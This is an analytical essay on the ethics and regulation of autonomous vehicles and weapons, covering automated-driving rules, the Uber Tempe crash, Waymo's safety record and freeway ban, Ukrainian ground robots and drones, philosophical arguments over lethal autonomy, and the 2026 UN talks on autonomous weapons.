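German policymakers had already rejected one of the survey's main preferences, sparing the young over the old. In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life above animals and property, and they prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age or sex. A 2021 German law includes a similar ban.

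The commission prohibits offsetting victims against one another but says that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. One could reconcile these positions by arguing that a general policy lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows which group they will be in. But a car that always steers towards the smaller group would be following a general policy and also sacrificing particular people, so it is unclear whether the rules allow it.

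### Are dilemmas a test of ethics?

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to using such dilemmas to test whether a machine behaves ethically. Researchers in machine learning compare programs with benchmarks, which consist of a set of data and a way of scoring programs on it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If the Moral Machine serves as a benchmark, the data are people's answers, and a program scores well by giving the answers most people gave.
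2. The score therefore measures agreement with the people who answered.
3. People can agree on something that is wrong.
4. So the score doesn't measure how ethical the program is.

Some researchers came close to using the survey this way. Awad said its purpose was descriptive, but he and two other members of the team helped propose a system that would automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's votes. LaCroix adds that opinions about dilemmas may change over time and that the data overrepresent people with easy internet access.

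LaCroix also argues that researchers have misunderstood why philosophers use dilemmas. Foot compared the tram driver with a judge who could stop a riot and save five lives by having one innocent person executed. Most people think the driver may steer towards the one worker but the judge may not frame the innocent person. The numbers are the same in both cases, so philosophers use the contrast to work out what else matters. Neither case has a correct answer for a program to match.

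The argument against benchmarks is convincing, but the survey could still have a political use. A government may want to know whether a rule will outrage people before adopting it. If most people would refuse to ride in a car that followed the best rule, that is a reason to explain the rule better or phase it in.

### How ordinary driving shares out risk

A self-driving car affects who is likely to get hurt even if it never faces a crash dilemma. Poszler (2024) points out in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* that the car must decide how much distance to keep from others, and that such decisions determine how fairly risk is distributed in traffic.

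Suppose a driverless taxi carrying one passenger overtakes a cyclist while a car carrying two people approaches from the other direction. The more room the taxi gives the cyclist, the closer it gets to the oncoming car. All the numbers here are invented. Half of the collisions with a cyclist cause a serious injury, and each collision with an oncoming car causes 0.2 serious injuries on average. The table gives expected figures per million overtakings.

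| Gap to the cyclist | Collisions with the cyclist | Collisions with the oncoming car | Serious injuries: cyclists | Serious injuries: people in the cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 12 | 2 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| 1.5 metres | 6 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 metres | 2 | 18 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

A taxi company that cared only about its passengers would choose 1 metre. Someone who wanted the fewest injuries would choose 1.5 metres, but the cyclist's risk would then be nine times that of each person in the cars (3 in a million against 0.33). At 2 metres the individual risks are almost equal, at 1 and 1.2 in a million, but total injuries rise by 0.6.

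One argument for 2 metres is that the taxi brings the danger, so its passenger should bear more of it. This justifies more risk for the passenger but not for the two people in the oncoming car, who are no more to blame than the cyclist. The taxi could also wait behind the cyclist until the road is clear, which would probably be safest for everyone and would delay the passenger by perhaps 20 seconds.

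Overtaking a cyclist at 1.5 metres instead of 1 metre reduces the risk only slightly on any one trip. Across a fleet that overtakes a million cyclists a week, the wider gap would prevent more than 120 serious injuries a year, which is probably more than the number of trolley problems any fleet would face in that time.

Developers can build such principles into a car's planning software. In 2023 Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published a planner that estimates each road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. It then weighs factors including the total risk, the risk to the worst-off person and how equally the risk is shared. They tested it in about 2,000 simulated situations. Someone must still choose the weights, but regulators and cyclists' groups could examine and debate them.

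### The Uber crash in Tempe

The less of the driving a person does, the less reason there is to blame them for how the car drives. Blame is difficult to assign when a company has automated the driving but still relies on a person to monitor it.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times. Each time the classification changed, the software disregarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on the safety driver to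 step in.

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Investigators gave this as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor supervision and doing too little about complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

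Watching the road was Vasquez's whole job, and a driver who looked up might have had time to brake, so she wasn't simply a "moral crumple zone", in Elish's phrase. But Uber had created a job that people are known to do badly and then removed the second person who might have noticed. It seems wrong that only Vasquez faced charges.

### The UK's user-in-charge

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for self-driving cars before anything goes wrong. If the government authorises a car as self-driving, a company must act as its "authorised self-driving entity" and take responsibility for how the car drives. The Act also distinguishes two kinds of journey.

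In some self-driving cars, a person sits where they could take control. While the car drives itself, this person is the "user-in-charge" and is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. They are still responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts. If the car issues a "transition demand", they must take over within a set time, after which they are responsible for the driving again.

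Other journeys have no user-in-charge. Everyone aboard is a passenger with no responsibility for the driving, and a licensed operator must oversee the trip and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

The Act would have done little for Vasquez, because an experimental car that needs constant watching wouldn't qualify as self-driving, and the person watching it would still count as its driver. The Act's benefit is that a company can't advertise a car as self-driving without accepting responsibility for the driving.

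California has also moved responsibility towards companies. Since its rules changed in April 2026, police can cite the company that owns a driverless car for a traffic violation (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*).

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, whose taxis drive without anyone at the wheel, has published the most detailed record of any driverless service. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. They were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The company made the comparison in four steps:

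1. It counted the crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. Companies must report these to the federal government. The rate was 0.67 per million miles.
2. For the human rate, it used police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways.
3. It raised the human rate because, according to a federal estimate, police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes.
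4. It gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.

The resulting human rate was 3.77 per million miles, so the reduction was about 82 per cent (1 − 0.67/3.77). Without the third step, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction still about 74 per cent.

An independent study reached a similar result with different methods. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police. Other companies can't be compared this way because they don't publish how far their cars drive.

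There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do, but much less evidence about deaths. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect only about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance, which is too few for a firm comparison.

### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In a separate incident, a car tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department had imposed an earlier restriction in May after similar incidents. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety",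 which referred to cars repeatedly entering areas where construction workers were present.

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* counts eleven incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. According to the company, none caused a collision or an injury. The remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. A second recall, for cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, required only a software update.

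The ban doesn't conflict with the 82 per cent figure. Waymo left freeways out of the human benchmark, so the figure isn't evidence about freeway driving. An injury count also doesn't include cars that drive past road workers and miss them only by luck.

### What does a lower average justify?

Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars over the same distance. A reduction in injuries this large is a strong reason to let the cars operate where they achieved it. Regulators who keep such cars off the road out of caution also risk people's lives, although nobody can identify the people who are hurt as a result.

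Under the German commission's second rule, licensing automated systems isn't justifiable unless they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving. Meeting this minimum doesn't imply that a system is good enough, and Waymo says that its figures aren't meant to establish what is "safe enough".

One reason to ask for more is that the average driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, which ordinary cars can have too. That seems too dismissive of such a large difference, but a sober driver in a new car would gain less from switching than the figure suggests. The UK's Act sets a higher standard by requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe as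 "careful and competent" human drivers. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. He also warns that Waymo's software keeps changing, so miles driven on older versions are imperfect evidence about today's cars.

Average risk can also fall while some people's risk rises. Suppose a fleet prevents 100 injuries a year among passengers and pedestrians but causes five extra injuries among road workers. The workers could reasonably complain if the company could have protected them by keeping its cars out of closed lanes. This makes the freeway ban defensible, even though no worker has been hurt. The ban may also put some passengers at greater risk, because they will now take the freeway with human drivers, and regulators don't know whether Waymo's cars would have been safer there overall.

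A good average doesn't excuse a particular failure. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients can still be negligent with the next one. If a company ignores a known fault and somebody dies, it can't offset that death against the crashes it prevented.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's army uses ground robots mainly because aerial drones have made moving near the front so dangerous. The robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most were supply runs. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that in one brigade about 95 per cent of tasks were logistics or evacuation and only 2 per cent were combat.

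A rescue can be worthwhile even if it destroys several robots. One soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The army lost six robots trying to reach him, and the seventh brought him back alive. Commanders could hardly have justified risking seven crews to save one soldier.

Evacuating wounded soldiers by unmanned ground vehicle raises a question of consent that supply runs don't. The soldier lies on a slow, open vehicle that is an easy target, with no medic beside them. A platoon commander quoted in UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* says that the wounded don't always agree to be evacuated this way. A soldier who refuses may have no other way out, unlike a passenger who distrusts a driverless taxi and can call another one.

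Using the same robots for ammunition and casualties also creates a legal problem. The laws of war protect medical vehicles only while they do exclusively medical work. A robot that takes shells to the front is a lawful target, and a Russian drone pilot may not be able to tell that it is carrying a wounded man on the way back. Separate, marked evacuation robots would make the difference visible, but would help only if the enemy respected the marking.

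Some ground robots fight. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports that two Russian soldiers surrendered in the summer of 2025 to ground robots and aerial drones whose pilot was miles away. Later that year, Ukraine's Third Army Corps said that one robot with a machine gun had held off a Russian advance for 45 days. But Russian drones defeated an assault by 28 armed robots, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026).

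### How much of this was remote control?

Nearly all the ground robots used in Ukraine seem to have been remotely operated. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) reported in April that they were "mostly still remotely operated", with autonomy limited to functions such as highlighting enemy positions. The head of one robot maker, whom Bidochko cites, estimates that at most 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. The soldiers who gave themselves up in 2025 were therefore surrendering to a person, who could see their raised hands through a camera.

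Driving is being automated faster than shooting. In October 2026 a Ukrainian regiment reported a 20-kilometre supply run in which AI drove 93 per cent of the way. Another vehicle had first scanned the route with lasers to make a 3D model, which the supply robot used along with its own cameras to find its way. An operator took over for 1.4 kilometres, according to *93% of route without operator*, a report by Censor.NET. UNIAN describes what appears to be the same trip as one "without human intervention", which is wrong if the regiment's figures are right. In December a company announced that its AI had driven robots on a 17-hour route at the front, according to Katola (2026), *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*. Both missions were presented as world firsts.

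The regiment's commander for ground robots says the operator is turning from a driver into a dispatcher who will eventually manage several vehicles at once. This is mostly an improvement for supply runs, because a robot that can drive itself may still deliver water or bring back a casualty if Russian jamming cuts its link to the operator.

An armed robot that needs an operator's command for every shot can't fire when its communication link is jammed. This protects anyone it might have mistaken for an enemy, but it also makes the robot useless when its own side needs it most. An army under pressure therefore has a strong reason to let it fire without a command.

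## Unmanned aerial vehicles

Even a cheap unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, usually has some routine for flying without its pilot, because if it loses contact with its operator it has to keep flying, land or crash, whereas a ground robot can stop and wait. These routines make it easy to confuse "unmanned" with "autonomous".

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air transport, separates three terms:

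- An unmanned aircraft flies with no pilot on board.
- A remotely piloted aircraft is an unmanned aircraft that someone flies from a station elsewhere.
- An autonomous aircraft is an unmanned aircraft that doesn't allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight.

EU Regulation 2019/947 similarly defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot can't intervene. A survey drone that follows a preset route for an hour without pilot input is still remotely piloted if somebody could take over. The EU's aviation safety agency calls this automatic flight and permits it even in the lowest-risk category of drone operations, which excludes autonomous drones.

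These definitions cover only how the aircraft is flown. A remotely piloted drone could still select its own target, and an autonomous aircraft could carry a weapon that fires only when an officer gives the order.

### One attack, function by function

Suppose a soldier sends a small attack drone against a supply lorry 12 kilometres away. The soldier navigates by live video while software keeps the drone level. The soldier also identifies the lorry as military from its markings and chooses it as the target by selecting it on the screen. Software then locks on and steers the last 500 metres, because jamming often cuts the video near the front line.

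A drone that carries its explosive into the target does not "release" a weapon in the usual sense, but there is still a last moment when someone could call off the attack. At 100 km/h, the drone covers the final 500 metres in 18 seconds. If a child walks up to the lorry in that time, the soldier may be able to steer the drone away, provided the video link still works. If the link has failed, nobody can stop the attack after lock-on.

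The Rzeczpospolita report *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, published in Poland, describes this division of work as common in the AI-equipped drones that Russia and Ukraine had used before. It contrasts them with a newer Russian system that picks the target itself.

| Function | Piloted all the way | Last-mile guidance | Self-targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Person, with software keeping the drone level | Person, then machine | Machine, towards an area people chose |
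| Identification | Person | Person | Machine, using categories people trained it on |
| Choice of target | Person | Person | Machine |
| Release | Person | Machine, carrying out the person's choice | Machine |

With last-mile guidance, a person has looked at a specific target, such as a lorry, and decided to destroy it before the drone flies itself into the strike. Classifying drones only by whether they were flying themselves when they struck would miss this decision and group last-mile guidance with self-targeting, in which the drone selects the target.

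### A drone that declines to photograph people

Drones raise much milder questions when their task is photography. Bendel sketched a drone that would photograph plants and animals but not people. Its decision tree distinguishes between humans, animals, plants and objects. The drone can then take no photograph, photograph from a great height, or photograph from different heights.

Bendel's reason is that most people object to secret photographs, and he notes that cities such as Zurich had already restricted drones. He thinks the drone would stay fully functional. That is true for a botanist, but someone who wants to film a wedding could not do so unless the drone had a way to record consent.

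The drone's software also has to analyse live camera images of people to detect that it shouldn't photograph them, even if it saves nothing. A woman sunbathing on her roof can't tell whether the drone above her has this software, so she may reasonably feel watched either way. EU rules help a little by requiring operators to register even very light drones if they carry a sensor that can capture personal data, unless the drone is a toy.

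Bendel would let owners decide whether their vacuum cleaner spares ladybirds, but a photo drone's owner shouldn't decide whether it photographs other people, because their privacy isn't the owner's to give up. If the drone can't tell whether it is looking at a person or a scarecrow, it shouldn't take the picture, since missing a photo of a scarecrow is less serious than risking photographing someone who never agreed.

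Bendel wants the drone to consider animals as well, since being photographed might stress them. It should avoid birds in flight and not photograph them close up. In the decision tree, he assumes that drones hardly affect plants, although he mentions research suggesting that plants perceive more than people thought.

Experiments suggest that a drone needs more than a camera for the animal branch. In 2015 Elisabeth Vas and colleagues flew a drone towards birds 204 times and got within four metres without a visible reaction in 80 per cent of cases. Approaching from directly above disturbed the birds more, so height alone is a poor rule. In the same year Mark Ditmer and colleagues flew drones over American black bears fitted with heart monitors. The bears seldom ran away, but their heart rates rose, in one case by 123 beats per minute. A drone that relied on the bears' behaviour would have classified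 them as calm, so designers would have to use studies like these to set a minimum distance beforehand.

### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper *Killer Robots* imagines an autonomous military aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. It had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks who should stand trial for this war crime, and argues roughly as follows:

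1. Killing in war is permissible only if some person or other responsible agent can answer for it.
2. The programmers can't answer for what the weapon chooses if it learns and acts independently, especially if they warned the army that it might attack the wrong people.
3. The commander can't answer for it either, because the order to send the weapon didn't determine whom it would attack.
4. The machine can't answer for it, because nobody can punish a thing that doesn't suffer.
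5. So nobody can answer for the killings that such a weapon chooses.
6. So it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow's argument goes further than the general worry about a responsibility gap, because it treats the gap as a reason not to use the weapon at all. He argues that respect for the enemy requires someone to answer for each killing, and that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody has to answer for their deaths.

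Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller rejected that requirement in 2016. They compared weapons to bridges, which engineers build to withstand storms up to an agreed strength. If a stronger storm brings a bridge down, people may die without anyone being to blame, but it wasn't wrong to build it. Simpson and Müller think a weapon should be judged mainly by whether it distributes risk fairly, for example by putting civilians in less danger than other weapons would. This is a good reply for deaths that result from rare errors. It is less satisfying for the surrendering soldiers, because the weapon, unlike a bridge, selects the people it kills.

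The premise about programmers depends heavily on the warning to the buyer. A company that knows its weapon can't recognise surrender, and sells it to an army that will use it against infantry, has taken more than a small technical risk. Warning the buyer makes the buyer partly responsible but doesn't obviously remove the company's share of the responsibility.

Himmelreich's point that commanders control deployment seems a strong objection to the premise that they are not responsible for what autonomous weapons do. An officer who deploys a weapon knowing that it might bomb prisoners is reckless. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control and are too young to be fully responsible. But we blame the adults who send children into battle. The premise holds only where the officer had no reason to expect such an attack.

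The safest premise is that the machine cannot suffer. If someone built a weapon that could, an army would have a reason not to send it to be shot down, which would remove much of the point of using it.

Even if all the premises hold, they apply only to weapons that form aims their makers didn't give them. A drone that attacks fuel tanks because engineers trained it to is much less independent than Sparrow's aircraft, and several people can be blamed for what it does.

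### Arkin's case for machines that obey the law

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that machines might eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. Allen's *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* describes Arkin's 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* as the first to give a design specification for robots that can use lethal force.

Arkin's case starts with the misconduct of human soldiers. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, such as by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. A robot feels no anger and takes no revenge. Because it is expendable, it can wait for certainty instead of shooting first to protect itself. It could also record crimes by soldiers on its own side.

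The main part of the design is an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack before the weapon fires. In simplified form, the rule is:

fire only if (no prohibition applies) and (at least one obligation to attack applies)

In Arkin's ethical governor, the prohibitions come from the law of war and the obligations from the mission's orders. If an attack satisfies both, the governor looks for the weapon and aiming point that would harm the fewest civilians, and cancels the attack if the expected harm is still out of proportion to the military gain. In one of Arkin's test cases, from 2006, an American drone crew in Afghanistan saw a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and held fire because their rules protected cemeteries. The governor would also block this attack if the cemetery were marked on its map.

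Writing an ethical governor's rules is easier than getting the software to recognize when they apply. A rule against attacking people who surrender is no use if the software can't tell someone raising their hands from someone about to throw a grenade. The governor also enforces only the rules it is given, so an army that wants a massacre can delete a prohibition, whereas a human soldier might refuse the order.

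In Arkin's funeral example, the crew followed the rule without a governor, and they were at a safe distance from the fighters. Like robots, remote pilots don't have to defend themselves, which is one of the greatest advantages a robot has over a frightened soldier. An autonomous drone should therefore have to behave better than a remotely piloted one, which is a higher standard than behaving better than exhausted infantry. A machine might still meet it, because pilots do get tired and angry.

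Arkin limits his own claim to narrow missions alongside soldiers, with few civilians nearby, and he has supported a moratorium until machines are good enough. His argument is for research and testing, not for using a drone merely because it's autonomous.

### The dignity objection

If Arkin is right, objections based on mistakes will become much weaker. The dignity objection will remain, because it applies even to the lawful killing of an enemy soldier. Its supporters argue that a human life is so valuable that only a person should decide whether to take it. They say a machine can't understand what it is taking and treats its victim as a pattern that matches a target. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an expert from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as saying that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor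 and machine operations".

Purves and colleagues hold that whoever decides to kill must act for the right reasons, whereas the dignity objection concerns what the victim is owed.

Philosophers such as Dieter Birnbacher doubt that autonomous weapons are special in violating their victims' dignity. Like an autonomous drone, a gunner who shells a map reference 20 kilometres away doesn't consider any particular life. If the drone violates its victims' dignity for this reason, so does the shelling, and anyone who thinks the drone is worse needs to explain why.

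One possible answer is that the gunner's commander has at least judged that this attack, at this place and time, is worth the deaths it will cause. Nobody makes that judgement when a drone spends six hours searching a district for people to kill. This answer is plausible for long searches over wide areas, but much less so for a drone that has two minutes to search one trench, because its commander knows roughly as much as the gunner's commander does.

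Dignity also has to be weighed against survival, since a villager near the trench would probably prefer whichever weapon was less likely to kill villagers. The dignity objection seems strong enough to count against machines that hunt people, but it doesn't apply to a drone that rams other drones.

### What is known about autonomous attacks

The best-known early case comes from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that drones had "hunted down" convoys of retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as an example of the autonomous weapons involved. It said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

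Article 36, a British campaign group, treats such reporting in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* as a clear sign that weapons that urgently needed regulation were coming into use. Many newspapers went further and announced the first killing by an autonomous drone. But the panel didn't say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or give evidence that a particular drone had chosen its own target. The manufacturer said that an operator has to select the target. The report is therefore evidence about what the weapon could do, but doesn't establish how the operators used it.

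In June 2026, *New Scientist* reported a claim by a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry that ten drones operating without human oversight had killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers two years earlier. Nobody has confirmed this. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence disclosed a Russian drone called the V2U. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, it uses a small Nvidia computer to fly and select targets, and navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the ground. The V2U was therefore probably designed to select targets itself, but its parts are not evidence of whether a person or the software chose the target in a particular attack.

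The strongest evidence so far comes from a strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station, hit the wall of the building next to it and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian officers and drone specialists concluded that operators had sent the drone to the station and that its software had then picked the exact target, probably propane tanks.

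Rzeczpospolita sets out their evidence. The drones had no antennas for remote control. This proves little by itself, because a drone on a preset route doesn't need one. Two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks contained Nvidia computers, and Nvidia confirmed that the one in a photograph was its product. The most important evidence was an unencrypted module in which specialists found terrain images and code. They concluded that engineers had trained the system to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

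The evidence is good but not conclusive. The drone missed the tanks, if it was aiming at them, so its target is inferred from its training. Ukrainian officials also have an interest in making Russia look reckless with its weapons. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, says that if the findings are correct, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

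In August, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, according to experts, there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. This can be true even though the drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people, because it was apparently looking for tanks. Whether a weapon targets people or vehicles matters for the rules that governments are discussing.

For most attacks, outsiders can't tell how much a person was involved. A drone with last-mile guidance and one that selects its own targets may carry the same computer and differ only in software, and the explosion often destroys the computer and the software with it. Armies have the mission records but seldom publish them. Manufacturers may exaggerate their drones' independence to attract buyers, while governments accused of a war crime have a reason to deny that their drones acted independently. WFTV's *Nations agree to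 extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places but not on a large scale.

### What the UN experts agreed in September 2026

Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that also covers mines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. At the 2021 review conference, most countries wanted to negotiate new law, but Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations.

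An expert group of the member states then met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to write the "elements" of a possible agreement. The group adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, who spoke at the preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements cover what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, which uses are illegal, human judgement and control, testing, and accountability. They don't create new legal obligations.

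The definition changed several times. The GGE on LAWS's December working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A draft from the day before adoption instead refers to components "operating together", which may make it harder to exclude a weapon whose targeting software runs on a separate computer. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the ability to select a target the core of the definition.

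Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch put the group's understanding of the text on record. According to the United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, and the group had declined to base it on the purpose the system was designed for. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, by contrast, refers to how people intend to use a weapon. Under the chair's reading, a drone that can choose its own targets would seem to count as autonomous even if a pilot chose them on a particular day. This reading is useful for cases like Libya, where outsiders don't know which mode the operators used.

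The definition has an exception for a "specific group of targets" that the people planning the attack have identified themselves. As with the directive's "specific target group", a whole category such as "tanks" doesn't qualify. The Zaporizhzhia drone, which killed three people, is hard to classify because perhaps only its operators know how its target was chosen. If they had picked out the propane tanks at that station as a group, Russia could argue that the exception applied. If they had sent the drone to attack any suitable object it found there, the exception wouldn't apply.

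The elements also call for human judgement and control, which the Italian delegation noted can be direct or indirect. An officer who limits the area and duration of an attack before launch might therefore be exercising control even if nobody is watching when the drone strikes. Türkiye stated for the record that it doesn't read the text as requiring constant direct control.

Reaching consensus required concessions. A July draft listed specific measures for putting control into practice, but Panama's delegate regretted that the final report lacked some of this guidance. Austria's delegate said a few countries had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

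### What the Red Cross and the states want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. It argues in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that weapons aimed at people would risk killing soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Police forces and armed groups might also acquire them.

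For the remaining weapons, the working paper proposes limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus that carries troops in the morning may be a lawful target then, but it could be full of schoolchildren by the time an autonomous weapon finds it. Earlier drafts contained this limit, but the July draft left it out.

The strike in Zaporizhzhia is a good argument for restoring the limit to military objects. A ban on weapons that target people probably wouldn't have covered a drone that was looking for propane tanks. The limit would have covered it, and no one would have had to show whether the station also supplied the Russian army's opponents.

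States disagree mostly about whether new law is necessary. At the September meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Arkin makes a similar argument, but with conditions that Russia omitted. The United States wanted several more years to work out how existing law applies. India asked for more discussion and warned against stigmatising the technology, while China wanted a next step that everyone could accept. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a basis for binding rules.

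Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate. Switzerland also wanted binding law but was open to combining it with political commitments. France could support negotiations and was willing to accept less if that would win everyone's support.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked the review conference in November to start negotiating a treaty. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections, and that the compromise came after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

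Under the compromise, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form it should take. That could be a binding protocol, but the countries haven't committed to one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to binding rules was "not closed". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution from October in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

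The decision goes beyond the previous mandate because the group now has to develop an instrument rather than only its elements. It doesn't change the position of the countries that blocked a treaty, and any of them can block the result in 2028. Meanwhile, existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, so an attack on a civilian petrol station may already be a war crime, whether a person or a machine chose the target.

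Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, has suggested the UN General Assembly as another forum, because a few countries can't veto a text there. Governments agreed the treaties against anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions outside the Convention. A new treaty made outside it could be stricter, but Russia and the United States wouldn't have to join, and South Africa has warned against splitting the talks. Members may also leave when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were withdrawing from the landmine treaty, citing the danger from Russia.
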